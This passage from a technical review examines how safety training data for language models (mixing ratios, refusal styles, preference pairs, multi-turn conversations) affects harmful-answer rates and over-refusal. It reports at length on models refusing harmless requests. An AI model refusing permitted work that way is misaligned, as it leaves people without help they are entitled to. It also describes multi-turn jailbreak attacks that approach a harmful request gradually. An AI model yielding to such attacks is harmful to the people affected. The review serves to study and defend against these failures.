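Fang and colleagues think that too much added data introduces noise that makes the model worse at recognizing what is unsafe. Another explanation is how they chose the examples. They rewrote the model's own unsafe responses as refusals and aimed for equal numbers of these "difficult" examples and easy ones, as long as there were enough difficult ones. Fewer than a tenth of the model's responses were unsafe to begin with, so a larger safety share could use up the difficult examples and leave a mix of mostly easy ones.

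That change would matter, because the difficult examples accounted for most of the reduction in Llama 3's harmful answers. With no safety data, the model's average rate of harmful answers was 6.28%. With safety data at 10%, the rate was 4.99% when the team discarded the difficult examples and 0.58% when it rewrote and kept them. If the supply did run out, the curve would partly reflect a change in the kind of safety data as its share grew. The number of difficult examples at each ratio would show whether it ran out.

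The same study shows that 10% of the wrong data can be worse than none. These are the average rates of harmful answers after training on five different tasks:

| Safety data, 10% of the mix | OLMo 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2.5 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95% | 6.28% | 16.41% | 45.54% |
| BeaverTails | 14.01% | 31.60% | 42.21% | 43.42% |
| Aegis | 2.53% | 3.62% | 11.78% | 12.81% |
| The model's own, revised | 0.50% | 0.58% | 10.70% | 13.68% |

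BeaverTails made three of the four models much less safe and hardly changed the fourth. Aegis made three safer but made OLMo 2, which was already the safest, less safe. A report on any of the runs in the lower three rows could truthfully state "10% safety data".

### Which examples a model needs

In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also found that adding randomly chosen safety data gave inconsistent results and sometimes made models less safe. They suspected that many examples were wasted on requests the model already refused. To test this, they gave three models harmful prompts from Aegis and labeled a prompt "easy" if the model refused it and "hard" if the model answered it unsafely. They then paired every prompt with the same one-sentence refusal, so that the two groups differed only in their prompts. All three models were safer after training on the hard prompts than after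 training on the easy ones.

Their full method replaces this two-way split with a score:

1. Take a small set of harmful prompts with refusals and another with compliant answers. At each layer of the model, calculate the average internal activity for each set. Call the averages *C*ᵣ for the refusals and *C*ₐ for the compliant answers.
2. For any prompt and response, let *h* be the model's internal activity at the end of the response. Measure how much more *h* resembles the refusals with the formula cos(*h*, *C*ᵣ) − cos(*h*, *C*ₐ), where the cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way. Average this over all layers.
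3. For each example in the safety dataset, calculate the score for the dataset's response and for the response the model would give by itself.
4. Keep the examples where the dataset's response scores highest compared with the model's own.

With BeaverTails examples added at 1%, Llama 3's attack success rate averaged 59.23% over seven tasks when the examples were chosen at random and 13.70% when they were chosen by this score. The selection method changed the result by more than 45 points, even though the training set's size and source stayed the same.

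However, the score favours both prompts that the model handles badly and dataset responses that look like clear refusals. In a dataset with poor responses, selecting for clear refusals could account for much of the improvement. The experiment with identical refusals is better evidence that the choice of prompts itself matters.

Whether an example is hard depends on the model. Of 1,000 harmful prompts, there may be 600 that one model doesn't already refuse and only 50 that another doesn't, so two teams could use identical files and get very different amounts of useful training from them. A developer can easily report this by running the starting model on the harmful prompts and giving the share it already refuses.

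### Why the best ratio doesn't carry over

Each of these studies describes a mix that its authors considered good, or at least good enough. The share of harmful examples in them runs from about 2% to 91%:

| Study | Starting model | Harmful examples | Look-alikes and other targeted harmless examples | Other data | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bianchi and colleagues | No assistant training | 500–1,000 | Few, if any | 20,000 general | 2–5% |
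| *WILDTEAMING at Scale* | No assistant training | 100,000 | 100,000 | 300,000 general | 20% |
| Menezes and colleagues, version 4 | Trained on 291,223 instructions | 1,539 | 280 | 1,700 general | 44% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Reasoning model | 1,000 | 100 | None | 91% |
| Fang and colleagues | Chatbots with safety training | Up to 10% of the total | Not counted separately | At least 90% task data | Up to 10% |

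Much of the spread comes from whether the percentages count earlier training. The Portuguese model was first trained on 291,223 general instructions. Refusals were 44% of the examples in the later mix but about 0.5% of the examples across both stages. WildTeaming used a single stage, so its 20% already includes the general instructions.

The studies also held different things fixed. Fang and colleagues kept the total number of examples constant, so each extra safety example replaced a maths problem, while Menezes and colleagues kept the refusals constant and added general examples. A mix with 30% safety data could come from removing task data, adding safety data or cutting general data, and these changes may not have the same effect.

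The amount of safety data needed also depends on how much safety the model loses in fine-tuning. In the DataRx experiments, fine-tuning on ordinary tasks did much more damage in most cases when the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) was ten times higher. Mistral, which had the weakest refusals at the start, became less safe even at the lower rate. A share of safety data that protects Llama 3 at a low learning rate could be far too small for Mistral at a high one.

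Finally, the teams used different criteria. Menezes and colleagues chose their 40% with a score that combines safety with over-refusal. Fang and colleagues chose 10% by the rate of harmful answers alone, and checked the models' accuracy on the tasks but not whether they refused harmless requests. Had they measured over-refusal, they might have preferred a different ratio. A published optimum is a reasonable starting point for a team with a similar model and goal, but weak evidence that another team's dataset has the wrong proportions.

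### 248 prompts against 22,000

The kind of harmless data can matter more than the amount. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* used GPT-4o to turn each harmful training prompt into a harmless one while keeping as much of the original wording as possible. For example, a request for steps to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for steps to open a filing cabinet and retrieve documents "legally and securely". The researchers kept only the rewritten prompts that GPT-4o would answer.

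A safety-trained model is most likely to refuse these matched prompts by mistake. In one setting, a Llama 3 model trained on harmful prompts, with Alpaca as the benign data, refused 71% of the matched prompts. The researchers then reworded the prompts in three stages, each further from the original, and the rate fell to 45% by the last stage. Without this training, the model refused fewer than 4% at every stage.

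They then compared two sets of benign training data: about 22,000 Alpaca instructions, or 248 matched prompts. The starting models were versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 whose refusals other developers had removed. Averaged over five sets of harmless prompts and three sets of harmful ones, the results were:

| Model | Benign training data | Harmless prompts refused | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | About 22,000 from Alpaca | 89.6% | 0.5% |
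| Llama 3 | 248 matched prompts | 28.5% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5 | About 22,000 from Alpaca | 67.5% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | 248 matched prompts | 28.5% | 3.2% |

With about 1/90 as many benign examples, over-refusal fell by 39 to 61 points and the attack success rate rose by 3 or 4. The researchers scored both rates by keyword matching, but errors from that method are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

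In the Alpaca results, the Llama 3 model refused 96% of the school maths problems in GSM8K, even though they look nothing like harmful requests. Bianchi and colleagues also mixed safety examples with about 20,000 Alpaca instructions, but their models still answered ordinary instructions normally. The two studies must therefore differ in something besides the number and kind of benign examples.

A likely candidate is weighting. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* gives the quantity that training minimises as

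α (total loss on harmful examples) + (1 − α) (total loss on benign examples)

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that the researchers choose. Suppose there are 250 harmful examples and α is 0.2. If the software really adds up the losses, the harmful examples have 0.3% of the total weight alongside 22,000 Alpaca examples and 20% alongside 248 matched ones. If it averages each set first, as training software often does, they have 20% in both cases, and each harmful example counts about 22 times as much as each Alpaca example.

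The near-total refusals suggest something closer to the second case. If so, the 22,000 Alpaca examples had much less influence than their number implies, and "248 against 22,000" exaggerates the efficiency of the matched prompts. The comparison still shows a large advantage for matched data under the same settings, but it doesn't show that 22,000 ordinary instructions are useless when training gives every example equal weight.

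WildJailbreak is a second case, without this complication. Training on 300,000 general examples didn't stop the model from refusing harmless prompts in disguise. In the smallest run with all four kinds, about 500 adversarial benign examples kept such refusals to 8.8%, but they had only about 500 adversarial harmful examples to counteract and might not be enough against 50,000. In both studies, though, the benign examples that helped were those that shared superficial features with the harmful ones, the filing cabinet in one study and the disguise in the other.

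This also makes a benign dataset less useful to other teams. The 248 prompts match one set of harmful examples, and the rewording experiment suggests that they would lose some of their advantage if another team combined them with its own harmful data.

### What to write down

Leaving out benign examples changed over-refusal by 53 points, and changing their source changed it by 61. Both effects are larger than almost any difference a paper would claim. Using only adversarial data changed the ASR by 13 points at equal size, and the choice of examples within one dataset changed it by 45. By the disclosure rule, nearly every safety claim therefore needs a count for each kind of example. Percentages are optional, since readers can calculate any ratio from the counts.

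Most of an adequate entry for the main WildJailbreak run can be filled in from the paper:

| Kind | Examples used | Where the prompts came from |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful | 50,000 | GPT-4, for 13 categories of risk |
| Plain benign | 50,000 | GPT-4, modelled on XSTest's categories and on sensitive topics |
| Adversarial harmful | 50,000 | Plain harmful prompts, rewritten by GPT-4 and Mixtral |
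| Adversarial benign | 50,000 | Plain benign prompts, rewritten in the same way |
| General | About 300,000 | Tulu2Mix, an existing collection, without its refusals |
| Epochs | 2 | |
| Weights or repeated examples | None mentioned | |

The third column matters most for the benign prompts. It shows that the plain ones imitate XSTest, so a good XSTest score partly results from training for that kind of question. It also shows that the adversarial ones use the same tricks as the harmful prompts.

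"None mentioned" in the last row leaves a small gap that "every example had equal weight" would fill. Teams that use weights should give their values and say whether the software adds or averages the losses. Teams that repeat some examples, as Menezes and colleagues did with those about crises, should give the counts before and after repetition. Teams that include variations on one request should also give both counts, since "1,539 refusals from 465 requests" is more informative than either number alone.

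Response length can change the balance too. The SFT loss has one term for each token, so unless the software corrects for length, a 300-token refusal has ten times the weight of a 30-token one in the loss. A total token count for each kind of example would reveal this, and a short script can produce it.

An experiment that varies the mix should report these entries for every run. WildTeaming documents its main run well but omits the sizes of the reduced ones, so readers must use indirect arguments to separate the effect of removing benign examples from the effect of having less data. One more column in the results, giving the number of examples for each row, would have been enough.

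## What a safe response looked like

Teams train models on target responses that range from one stock sentence to several paragraphs of alternatives. A count of harmful examples doesn't show which kind of response a team used.

Take two requests about the neighbour's dog. "How do I kill my neighbour's dog without anyone finding out?" is plainly harmful. "How much slug bait is dangerous for a dog?" is dual-use, because either a worried owner or a poisoner could send it. Four invented types of response look like this:

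| Type | To the harmful request | To the dual-use request |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." | "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." |
| Refusal with reasons | "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that. Killing a pet is cruel and a crime." | "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that. Someone could use a dose to poison an animal." |
| Reasons only | "Killing a pet is cruel and a crime." | "Someone could use a dose to poison an animal." |
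| Safe partial answer | "I won't help you hurt the dog, but I can help you complain about the barking." | "Treat any amount as an emergency. Call a vet now and have the packet ready." |

The fixed refusal is the same for every harmful prompt, so the model can learn to produce it from any cue that marks those prompts, such as the word "kill". Reasons vary with the request, so the model has to use what the prompt is about to predict "killing a pet" rather than "forging a cheque". In a refusal with reasons, a crude cue is enough to predict the opening words, and only the rest depends on the request. The partial answer shows the model which detail to withhold (the dose) and what it can still offer.

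### Refusal sentences and reasons

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, compared the first three types. They took safety examples from Bianchi and colleagues' dataset and had a Llama model rewrite each response as a refusal sentence, as reasons, or as both. They then fine-tuned four base models, which had no earlier assistant training, on these examples plus 1,024 general instructions. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were:

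| Safety examples | Safe XSTest prompts refused: sentence only | Reasons only | Both | Harmful prompts answered: sentence only | Reasons only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 52% | 29% | 61% | 2% | 6% | 2% |
| 512 | 68% | 25% | 63% | 0% | 4% | 1% |
| 1,024 | 76% | 29% | 64% | 0% | 1% | 2% |
| 2,048 | 84% | 30% | 65% | 0% | 0% | 1% |

The harmful prompts come from a test called MaliciousInstruct. On AdvBench, the Llama models answered at most 3% of harmful prompts in every version.

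Training on reasons alone gave the lowest over-refusal at every size, and also in the Mistral, Gemma and Qwen models. Length doesn't explain the gap. When Kim and Kim cut the reasons to one sentence, about as long as the refusals, the Llama model refused 26% of the XSTest prompts, half the rate of the model trained on refusal sentences.

The table also suggests that advice about mixing ratios should take the type of safe response into account. Going from 256 to 2,048 safety examples raised Llama's over-refusal by 32 points with refusal sentences and by one point with reasons. The difference was smaller in the other three models, where over-refusal rose by 10 to 15 points with refusal sentences and 7 to 11 points with reasons. When a team attributes over-refusal to too many harmful examples, its choice of response may be part of the cause.

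Kim and Kim write that reasons-only training keeps safety "comparable", though it may be slightly less safe. Averaged over the four models and four sizes, the models answered 5.1% of MaliciousInstruct prompts when trained with reasons only, 2.5% with both parts and 0.4% with refusal sentences only. The judge could account for much of this difference. When GPT-5.1 rescored the 256-example models, the reasons-only average fell from 4.5% to 1%. An answer that never says "I can't" is presumably harder to recognise as a refusal.

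On adversarial prompts, models trained on refusal sentences alone did no better than the others and sometimes did much worse. On average over four tests, the Mistral model answered 27% of harmful prompts when trained on refusal sentences only, 15% when trained on reasons only and 16% when trained on both.

### The opening words

Several further experiments suggest that models learn to refuse safe prompts more from a predictable opening in the safety data than from the refusals themselves. Moving the refusal sentence from the start of each response to the end cut the Llama model's refusals on XSTest from 61% to 40%. Kim and Kim also put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every reasons-only response in the safety data. This raised refusals of safe prompts by 11 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, probably because the phrase appeared only after harmful requests and the models learned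 to associate it with them.

The models' first words fit this account. Kim and Kim measured the entropy of the first token, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the probability of each possible token. On AdvBench, the entropy was 0.04 for the Llama model trained on both parts and 1.11 for the one trained on reasons. These values are roughly equivalent to having one candidate and three equally likely candidates, respectively.

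Varying the wording helped less. Replacing the original refusals with fifteen hand-written sentences cut Llama's refusals on XSTest from 61% to 45% but made no difference for Gemma. Mistral answered 10% of AdvBench prompts, up from 1%. The comparison is also hard to interpret, because the rewriting had kept the original refusals' wording where possible. Nobody counted how many different sentences that left, so the "fixed" version may have contained more than fifteen.

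The over-refusal figures depend on an unusually strict judge, which was instructed to count any disclaimer or apology as a refusal, even if the requested help follows. One reply to "How do I shoot a goal in football?" apologised for having no body and then gave shooting tips, and Kim and Kim class it as a failure. For the reasons-only Llama model, the strict judge counted 71% of XSTest replies as compliant, close to the human graders' 74%, while a looser judge counted 81%. But Kim and Kim made this check only on models trained without refusal sentences, so some of the gap between versions could be due to stray apologies rather than withheld help.

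Kim and Kim found that 1,922 of the 2,163 responses (89%) in Bianchi and colleagues' full dataset were refusals followed by reasons. Teams that use the dataset unchanged are therefore training mostly on this "both" type, whether or not they say so.

### Training for partial answers

A model that learns only to comply or refuse has to do one or the other when it gets a dual-use request. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025), which describes OpenAI's alternative, shows that o3, an OpenAI model trained to refuse, gave detailed specifications for igniting a firework compound when the request sounded technical, but refused a slightly more suspicious wording of the same request.

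Safe-completion training has two stages. In the first, SFT, a reasoning model sees each prompt together with the relevant safety policy. It chooses between a direct answer, a limited answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. The team removes the policy from the prompt and trains on both the written reasoning and the answer. The second stage is reinforcement learning with the reward

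*r* = *h* × *s*

where *h* is helpfulness and *s* is safety, both between 0 and 1. Suppose a full answer to the slug bait question scores *h* = 1 and *s* = 0, a curt refusal 0.1 and 1, and the advice to call a vet 0.7 and 1. The rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.7, so training favours the advice. (These scores are invented.) Helpfulness includes useful alternatives, so a good refusal can also earn a high reward.

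To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini. The architecture, the amount of safety training and the rest of the training data were the same, and only the approach to safety training differed. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, a released model trained with safe completions. People who had not seen OpenAI's policy judged answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour:

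| Pair | Model | Judged safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | Refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled | Safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
| Released models | o3 | 85% | 32% |
| Released models | GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The released models differ in architecture, training data and general ability, any of which could affect safety, so the five-point gain between them may not be due entirely to safe completions. The gain in the controlled pair was three points. Yuan and colleagues take GPT-5's stronger results as a sign that the method suits more capable models. That may be right, but GPT-5 could also be safer for unrelated reasons.

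Automated grading of about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users gave similar results. In the controlled pair, safe-completion training improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same on plainly malicious ones, with a small decline on malicious requests about illicit behaviour. Helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. Much of that rise is nearly automatic, because a bare refusal gets the lowest score and safe-completion training rewards offering more, so the human preferences are better evidence of a real benefit.

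Even the controlled pair can't isolate the effect of the response's form, because the SFT examples and the reward changed together. The experiment supports the method as a whole but doesn't show how much the partial answers contributed.

"Partial answer" also covers different kinds of response. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) sorted 20 models' answers to dual-use prompts by type and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge their safety. On average, 58% of high-level answers that stayed on the risky topic were unsafe, compared with 19% of answers that turned the request into a safer task and addressed that task concretely. For slug bait, the first type might explain in general terms how the poison works, while the second might help the owner get to a vet.

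These rates don't prove that reframing causes the improvement, because the models chose how to answer each prompt. Direct answers were unsafe 52% of the time, slightly less than high-level answers, which suggests that models answered directly when the request was milder. Still, the 39-point gap is a good reason not to record both types simply as "safe partial answers".

### When "preferred" means less harmful

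Many public safety datasets consist of preference pairs, and some teams use them for SFT by keeping only the preferred responses. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* includes a model trained this way in its WildJailbreak experiments, with safety data from SafeRLHF, HH-RLHF (the public release of Bai and colleagues' comparisons) and a collection of "Do Anything Now" attacks.

| Training data | HarmBench, ASR | "Do Anything Now" attacks, ASR |
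|---|---|---|
| General data without refusals | 59.1% | 66.0% |
| The same, plus public safety data | 66.0% | 27.3% |
| General data with its original refusals | 20.8% | 49.7% |

The public safety data did not improve results on HarmBench. The increase from 59.1% to 66.0% is 11 prompts out of 159, or about 1.3 standard errors, so it is only weak evidence that the data made results worse. Results on "Do Anything Now" attacks improved, probably because the training data contained similar attacks.

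WildTeaming hypothesizes that the poor HarmBench result arose because a preferred response may be only the less bad of two, which makes it a poor target for SFT. Suppose one response to the dog question is a detailed poisoning plan, the other is vague advice to try poison, and a worker marks the vague one as safer. DPO uses the pair to make the vague advice more probable relative to the plan, which is an improvement. SFT drops the plan and trains the model to give the vague advice.

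Later evidence supports this for SafeRLHF. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to check the preferred responses in both datasets, and the model marked 82.2% as unsafe in SafeRLHF and 6.6% in HH-RLHF. The HH-RLHF figure is far below the 43.7% that Chehbouni and colleagues judged harmful in their sample of the harmlessness data. The two checks used different samples and definitions of harm, so the extent of the problem in HH-RLHF is unclear.

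In HH-RLHF, the preferred response can also be less safe than the rejected one. In one pair, the rejected response declines to give out a senator's home address, and the preferred one is "Sure, what's your question?" Only 10,931 of the 92,840 pairs from both datasets had a safe preferred response and an unsafe rejected one.

None of this tests the hypothesis directly. A direct test would compare a model trained on all the preferred responses with one trained on an equal number of safe responses. The result would also matter for the experiments on generator models, because Wang and colleagues drew their 50,000 SFT safety examples from SafeRLHF before they began training on preference pairs.

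Better labels can prevent the confusion. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), annotators label each response harmful or harmless, and also rank pairs of responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. A team can use the labels to discard harmful responses before SFT, even those ranked above the alternative.

### Recording the responses

The choice between reasons alone and reasons after a refusal sentence changed over-refusal on XSTest by 17 to 38 points in Kim and Kim's experiments. By the disclosure rule, almost any claim about over-refusal therefore needs the response type. A record for their 256-example run with both parts would look like this:

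| To record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Response types and counts | 256 refusals with reasons; no partial answers |
| Distinct refusal sentences | Not counted |
| Average length | 457 characters |
| Reasoning text before the answer | None mentioned |
| Training stage and objective | SFT on a base model, 10 epochs |

The second row needs little space. The training set in *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), for example, pairs 80 harmful prompts in rotation with eight short refusals, so each refusal appears ten times.

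Reasoning text needs its own row because the model learns from it too, as it did in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. If a team gives the generator a policy and deletes it before training, as OpenAI does, the policy belongs in the record with the generator's other instructions.

A disclosure of the reinforcement learning objective should include how the judge assigns rewards. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) describes an agent trained with rewards from a judge that compared its attempts with each other. The agent refused 87% of harmful tasks after this training, and 79% when trained with a judge that labelled each attempt separately, although each figure comes from a single training run.

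Developers who use preference data should describe both the preferred and the rejected responses. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) does this for the data used to train its reward model. For harmless prompts, the preferred response is an answer that passed a safety classifier, and the rejected one is an unnecessary refusal made from a template. Developers should also state whether "preferred" means safe or only safer than the rejected response, and whether they trained the model on the pairs or only to imitate the preferred responses.

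## Single-turn and multi-turn examples

A single-turn training example has one user message and one response. A multi-turn example is a longer conversation, in which the harmful request may come only after several innocent messages. Some attacks on chatbots approach the harmful request gradually, so that no message looks much worse than the one before. Developers who want a model to resist these attacks often train it on conversations, but describing the data as "multi-turn" leaves most of its structure unspecified.

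### Five parts of turn structure

One turn is a user message plus the reply to it. Suppose a bookshop's chatbot must not reveal the murderer's identity in a detective novel, and that this identity stands in for dangerous information. A customer asks who the characters are, then who had a motive, and then who did it. The chatbot answers the first two questions and declines the third.

| Property | In this conversation | In another dataset |
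|---|---|---|
| Number of turns | Three | One, with the customer asking for the murderer at once |
| Where the forbidden aim appears | The third message | The first message, or no single message |
| Earlier replies | Acceptable | The second reply all but names the murderer |
| Replies the model learns to reproduce | The last one | All three |
| System prompt | The shop's rule about endings | None |

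The fourth property is a setting in the training software. For user messages *u*₁ to *u*₃ and replies *a*₁ to *a*₃, the SFT loss becomes:

−[*m*₁ log *p*(*a*₁ | *u*₁) + *m*₂ log *p*(*a*₂ | *u*₁, *a*₁, *u*₂) + *m*₃ log *p*(*a*₃ | *u*₁, *a*₁, *u*₂, *a*₂, *u*₃)]

Each *m* is 1 if the model trains on that reply and 0 if the reply serves only as context. Suppose the second reply nearly names the murderer. The model learns to give such hints if *m*₂ = 1, but if *m*₂ = 0 it learns to decline even after giving one. The data files can be identical in both cases.

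Published datasets differ on this point. In *SaFeR-Steer*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) built 12,934 training conversations about images. They kept a conversation only if every reply passed a safety threshold, and they trained on all the replies.

*X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents XGuard-Train, a text dataset of 30,695 conversations. An automated attacker tried to draw harmful answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3. A judge scored each reply from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the attack ended at the first score of 5. The team then had another model replace that last reply with a refusal. The instructions covered only that reply, so earlier ones could stay in the data with scores as high as 4, which the scale defines as including explicitly prohibited content. The paper gives the learning rate and the number of epochs, but not which replies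 the trained model learned to reproduce.

### XGuard-Train and SafeMTData

Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on a general instruction collection, either alone or with one of two multi-turn safety datasets. One was a subset of 14,000 conversations from XGuard-Train. The other was SafeMTData, an earlier dataset that contains 1,680 conversations according to *X-Boundary* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They tested the models with two automated multi-turn attacks: X-Teaming, which produced XGuard-Train, and ActorAttack, which produced SafeMTData.

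| Safety data added | ASR, X-Teaming | ASR, ActorAttack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 44.0% | 62.3% |
| SafeMTData | 49.1% | 8.9% | 29.0% |
| XGuard-Train | 22.6% | 18.9% | 20.8% |

These figures come from the paper's text. Its results table has much higher X-Teaming rates for the two safety-trained models, 93.7% and 52.2%, which raise their averages to 51.3% and 35.6%. According to a note, the attacker had more plans and turns in these two runs. The baseline's 80.5% has no such note, so the table appears to compare a baseline under a weaker attack with safety-trained models under a stronger one. XGuard-Train's lead over SafeMTData is 8 points in the text and 16 in the table.

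Each dataset did best against the attack that had generated it. Rahman and colleagues suspect that SafeMTData is over-optimised for ActorAttack, but XGuard-Train may be over-optimised for X-Teaming in the same way. An average over these two attacks mostly reflects how far each dataset outperforms the other against the attack that generated it. A third attack, unrelated to either dataset, would have been a fairer test.

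The number of turns can't explain the difference, because it averages 5.10 in XGuard-Train and 5.08 in SafeMTData. The datasets differ in size, attack method and the models that generated them. The amount of general data probably differed too. Rahman and colleagues combined general and safety data "in a 1:2 ratio" without making clear which part was larger, so the XGuard-Train run could have included either 7,000 or 28,000 general examples. If both runs kept the same ratio, the XGuard-Train model was trained on about eight times as much general and safety data as the SafeMTData model.

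Training on conversations did little to reduce the attack success rate (ASR) of single prompts. On one test of adversarial prompts, the ASR was 25.8% without safety data, 27.3% with SafeMTData and 23.7% with XGuard-Train. On plain prompts, it was about 7% in all three cases. On a third test, of 13 jailbreak methods, XGuard-Train raised the ASR from 10% to 18%, although it lowered the rate slightly in a Qwen model.

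The Llama model's scores on maths, science and coding tests changed by no more than four points. However, Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 70% to 33% after training with SafeMTData, and to 63% with XGuard-Train.

### Conversations and over-refusal

Lu and colleagues measured how this kind of training affects responses to harmless requests. For the SFT and DPO runs they compared with their own method, X-Boundary, they mixed one part SafeMTData with two parts general conversations. They also tested circuit breaking, which changes the model's internal activity on harmful answers until it no longer resembles the original, rather than teaching the model to imitate refusals. X-Boundary adds a training term that separates the internal activity for refusals from the activity for benign prompts that look harmful.

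The results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct include PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful:

| Training | ASR, ActorAttack | XSTest refused | PHTest refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 6.8% | 13.7% |
| SFT, 1:2 mix | 19.5% | 27.2% | 57.3% |
| DPO, 1:2 mix | 17.5% | 20.0% | 41.0% |
| Circuit breaking, single-turn data | 36.5% | 12.0% | 26.0% |
| The same, plus multi-turn data | 16.5% | 23.6% | 52.0% |
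| The same, plus look-alike benign prompts | 15.0% | 14.0% | 35.3% |
| X-Boundary | 16.5% | 8.4% | 28.7% |

Lu and colleagues found that adding multi-turn data to single-turn data cut the attack success rate by 20 points but doubled over-refusal. The same trade-off appeared in Qwen and Mistral models. Adding harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones reversed part of the increase in over-refusal, as it did for single-turn data in *WILDTEAMING at Scale*.

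However, the data behind this comparison may not have been multi-turn. According to an appendix, the team collected harmful answers for circuit breaking through multi-turn attacks and added them with "their corresponding single-turn queries". The main text mentions only harmful queries from SafeMTData. If the appendix is right, the training examples still had one turn each, and the comparison shows the effect of adding more harmful answers, obtained through a different attack. The results table labels the row "multi-turn defense data", so its readers would have no reason to suspect this.

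The over-refusal tests also miss one likely side effect, because they consist of single prompts. If every training conversation that gradually narrows to a sensitive subject ends in a refusal, a model could learn to refuse late in any such conversation. If a pet owner asks about garden products, then slug bait, then doses, the model might refuse to answer the third question. Harmless conversations that narrow in the same way would teach the model the difference, and Hu and colleagues did include benign dialogues in their training data.

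### 400 single-turn examples

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, trained models to resist multi-turn attacks without using any conversations. They used 400 harmful requests, each with a safe response and a rejected one. They trained five models of 1 to 27 billion parameters and ran seven multi-turn attacks on each. The average attack success rate was 29.0%. The best alternative for each model, out of seven other methods trained on the same 400 examples, averaged 51.9%.

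TRACE, their training method, gives more weight to some tokens of the safe response than to others. It compares the original model with a copy that has lost its tendency to refuse. For each token *y*ⱼ, the two models' probabilities give a score *r*ⱼ, and a second formula passes part of each later score back to the tokens before it:

*r*ⱼ = log *p*(*y*ⱼ | original) − log *p*(*y*ⱼ | copy)

*G*ⱼ = *r*ⱼ + 0.5 *G*ⱼ₊₁

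In "I cannot help", the two models' predictions differ most at "cannot". The second formula assigns some of the credit to "I", so training also strengthens the word that leads into the refusal. When Li and colleagues used only *r*ⱼ, the average attack success rate (ASR) for Llama-3.1-8B rose from 27.1% to 43.6%. For the rejected response, TRACE selects up to ten tokens and trains against them and their most likely substitutes.

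Why should training on single requests affect conversations? Li and colleagues state the assumption they rely on. Let *c* be a point in a conversation and *s* a point in a training example with the same harmful aim. Let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the probability that the next token is unsafe, before and after training. The assumption is that the two contexts differ by at most a factor of *e*^ε:

*q*₁(*c*) ≤ *e*^ε *q*₁(*s*) and *q*₀(*s*) ≤ *e*^ε *q*₀(*c*)

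If training cuts the probability at *s* by a factor of *e*^Δ, then

*q*₁(*c*) ≤ *e*^(2ε − Δ) *q*₀(*c*)

Suppose training makes unsafe tokens 20 times less likely in the single-turn example. If the contexts differ by at most a factor of 2, unsafe tokens become at least 5 times less likely in the conversation. If the contexts can differ by a factor of 5, the formula does not guarantee any reduction, because 5 × 5 is more than 20.

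Li and colleagues write that this assumption, "not a property of the data", links their training data to the multi-turn tests. Their comparisons support this. For Llama-3.1-8B, the seven attack success rates average about 60% before training, 60% after SFT on the safe responses and 59% after DPO on the pairs. The same 400 examples therefore gave almost no protection with these standard methods but a great deal with TRACE.

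Some of TRACE's protection comes from over-refusal. It raised the share of safe XSTest prompts that the Llama model refused from 5.5% to 17.2%. A milder setting lowered this to 12.2%, close to the 11.8% for another method, W-DOOR. At that setting, TRACE's average attack success rate was 31.3%, compared with 59.3% for W-DOOR, so refusing more often can't account for most of the gain.

There are two other reasons for some caution. Li and colleagues tuned their settings for the Llama model on the same benchmarks they report, although similar settings also worked on the other four models. The multi-turn figures for the original Qwen-3.5-27B are also identical to those for the original Llama-3.1-8B, probably because of a copying error, so it's unclear how much the Qwen model improved.

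### Changing only the number of turns

Hu and colleagues come closest to isolating turn structure. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model that handles images and text on either single-turn or multi-turn data, then measured how often it passed a multi-turn safety test (higher is better):

| Training data | SFT | SFT, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Single-turn | 21.8% | 17.1% |
| Multi-turn | 41.6% | 55.5% |

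The untrained model passed 12.6% of the time. Hu and colleagues conclude that multi-turn training is "necessary for dynamic safety", meaning safety over a whole conversation. That conclusion is too strong if it extends to text models, given TRACE's results with 400 single requests.

The comparison also doesn't establish that the multi-turn format caused the difference. Hu and colleagues don't give the single-turn set's size or source in their account of the experiment. Even if both sets had 12,934 examples, the multi-turn set would contain about 80,000 replies to learn from, because its conversations average 6.23 turns, while the single-turn set would contain 12,934. The test conversations also came from much the same process as the multi-turn training data.

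Evidence from ordinary chat suggests that even a small share of multi-turn examples could matter. *TurnWise* (2026) reports that adding synthetic conversations to preference training raised scores on a multi-turn test by up to 9.2 points, and that scores still improved when these conversations made up less than 5% of the preference data. Supervised fine-tuning on such conversations gave larger gains but lowered scores on single-turn tests of knowledge and instruction-following.

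None of these studies varies only the number of turns, so turn structure is the least well isolated of the properties covered so far. XGuard-Train would be a good starting point for isolating it, because every conversation in it grew out of a plain harmful request from WildJailbreak. A team could train one model on the conversations and another on the original requests, using the same final refusals for both and computing the loss only on those refusals. Testing both models on single prompts and on an unrelated multi-turn attack would show what the extra turns contribute.

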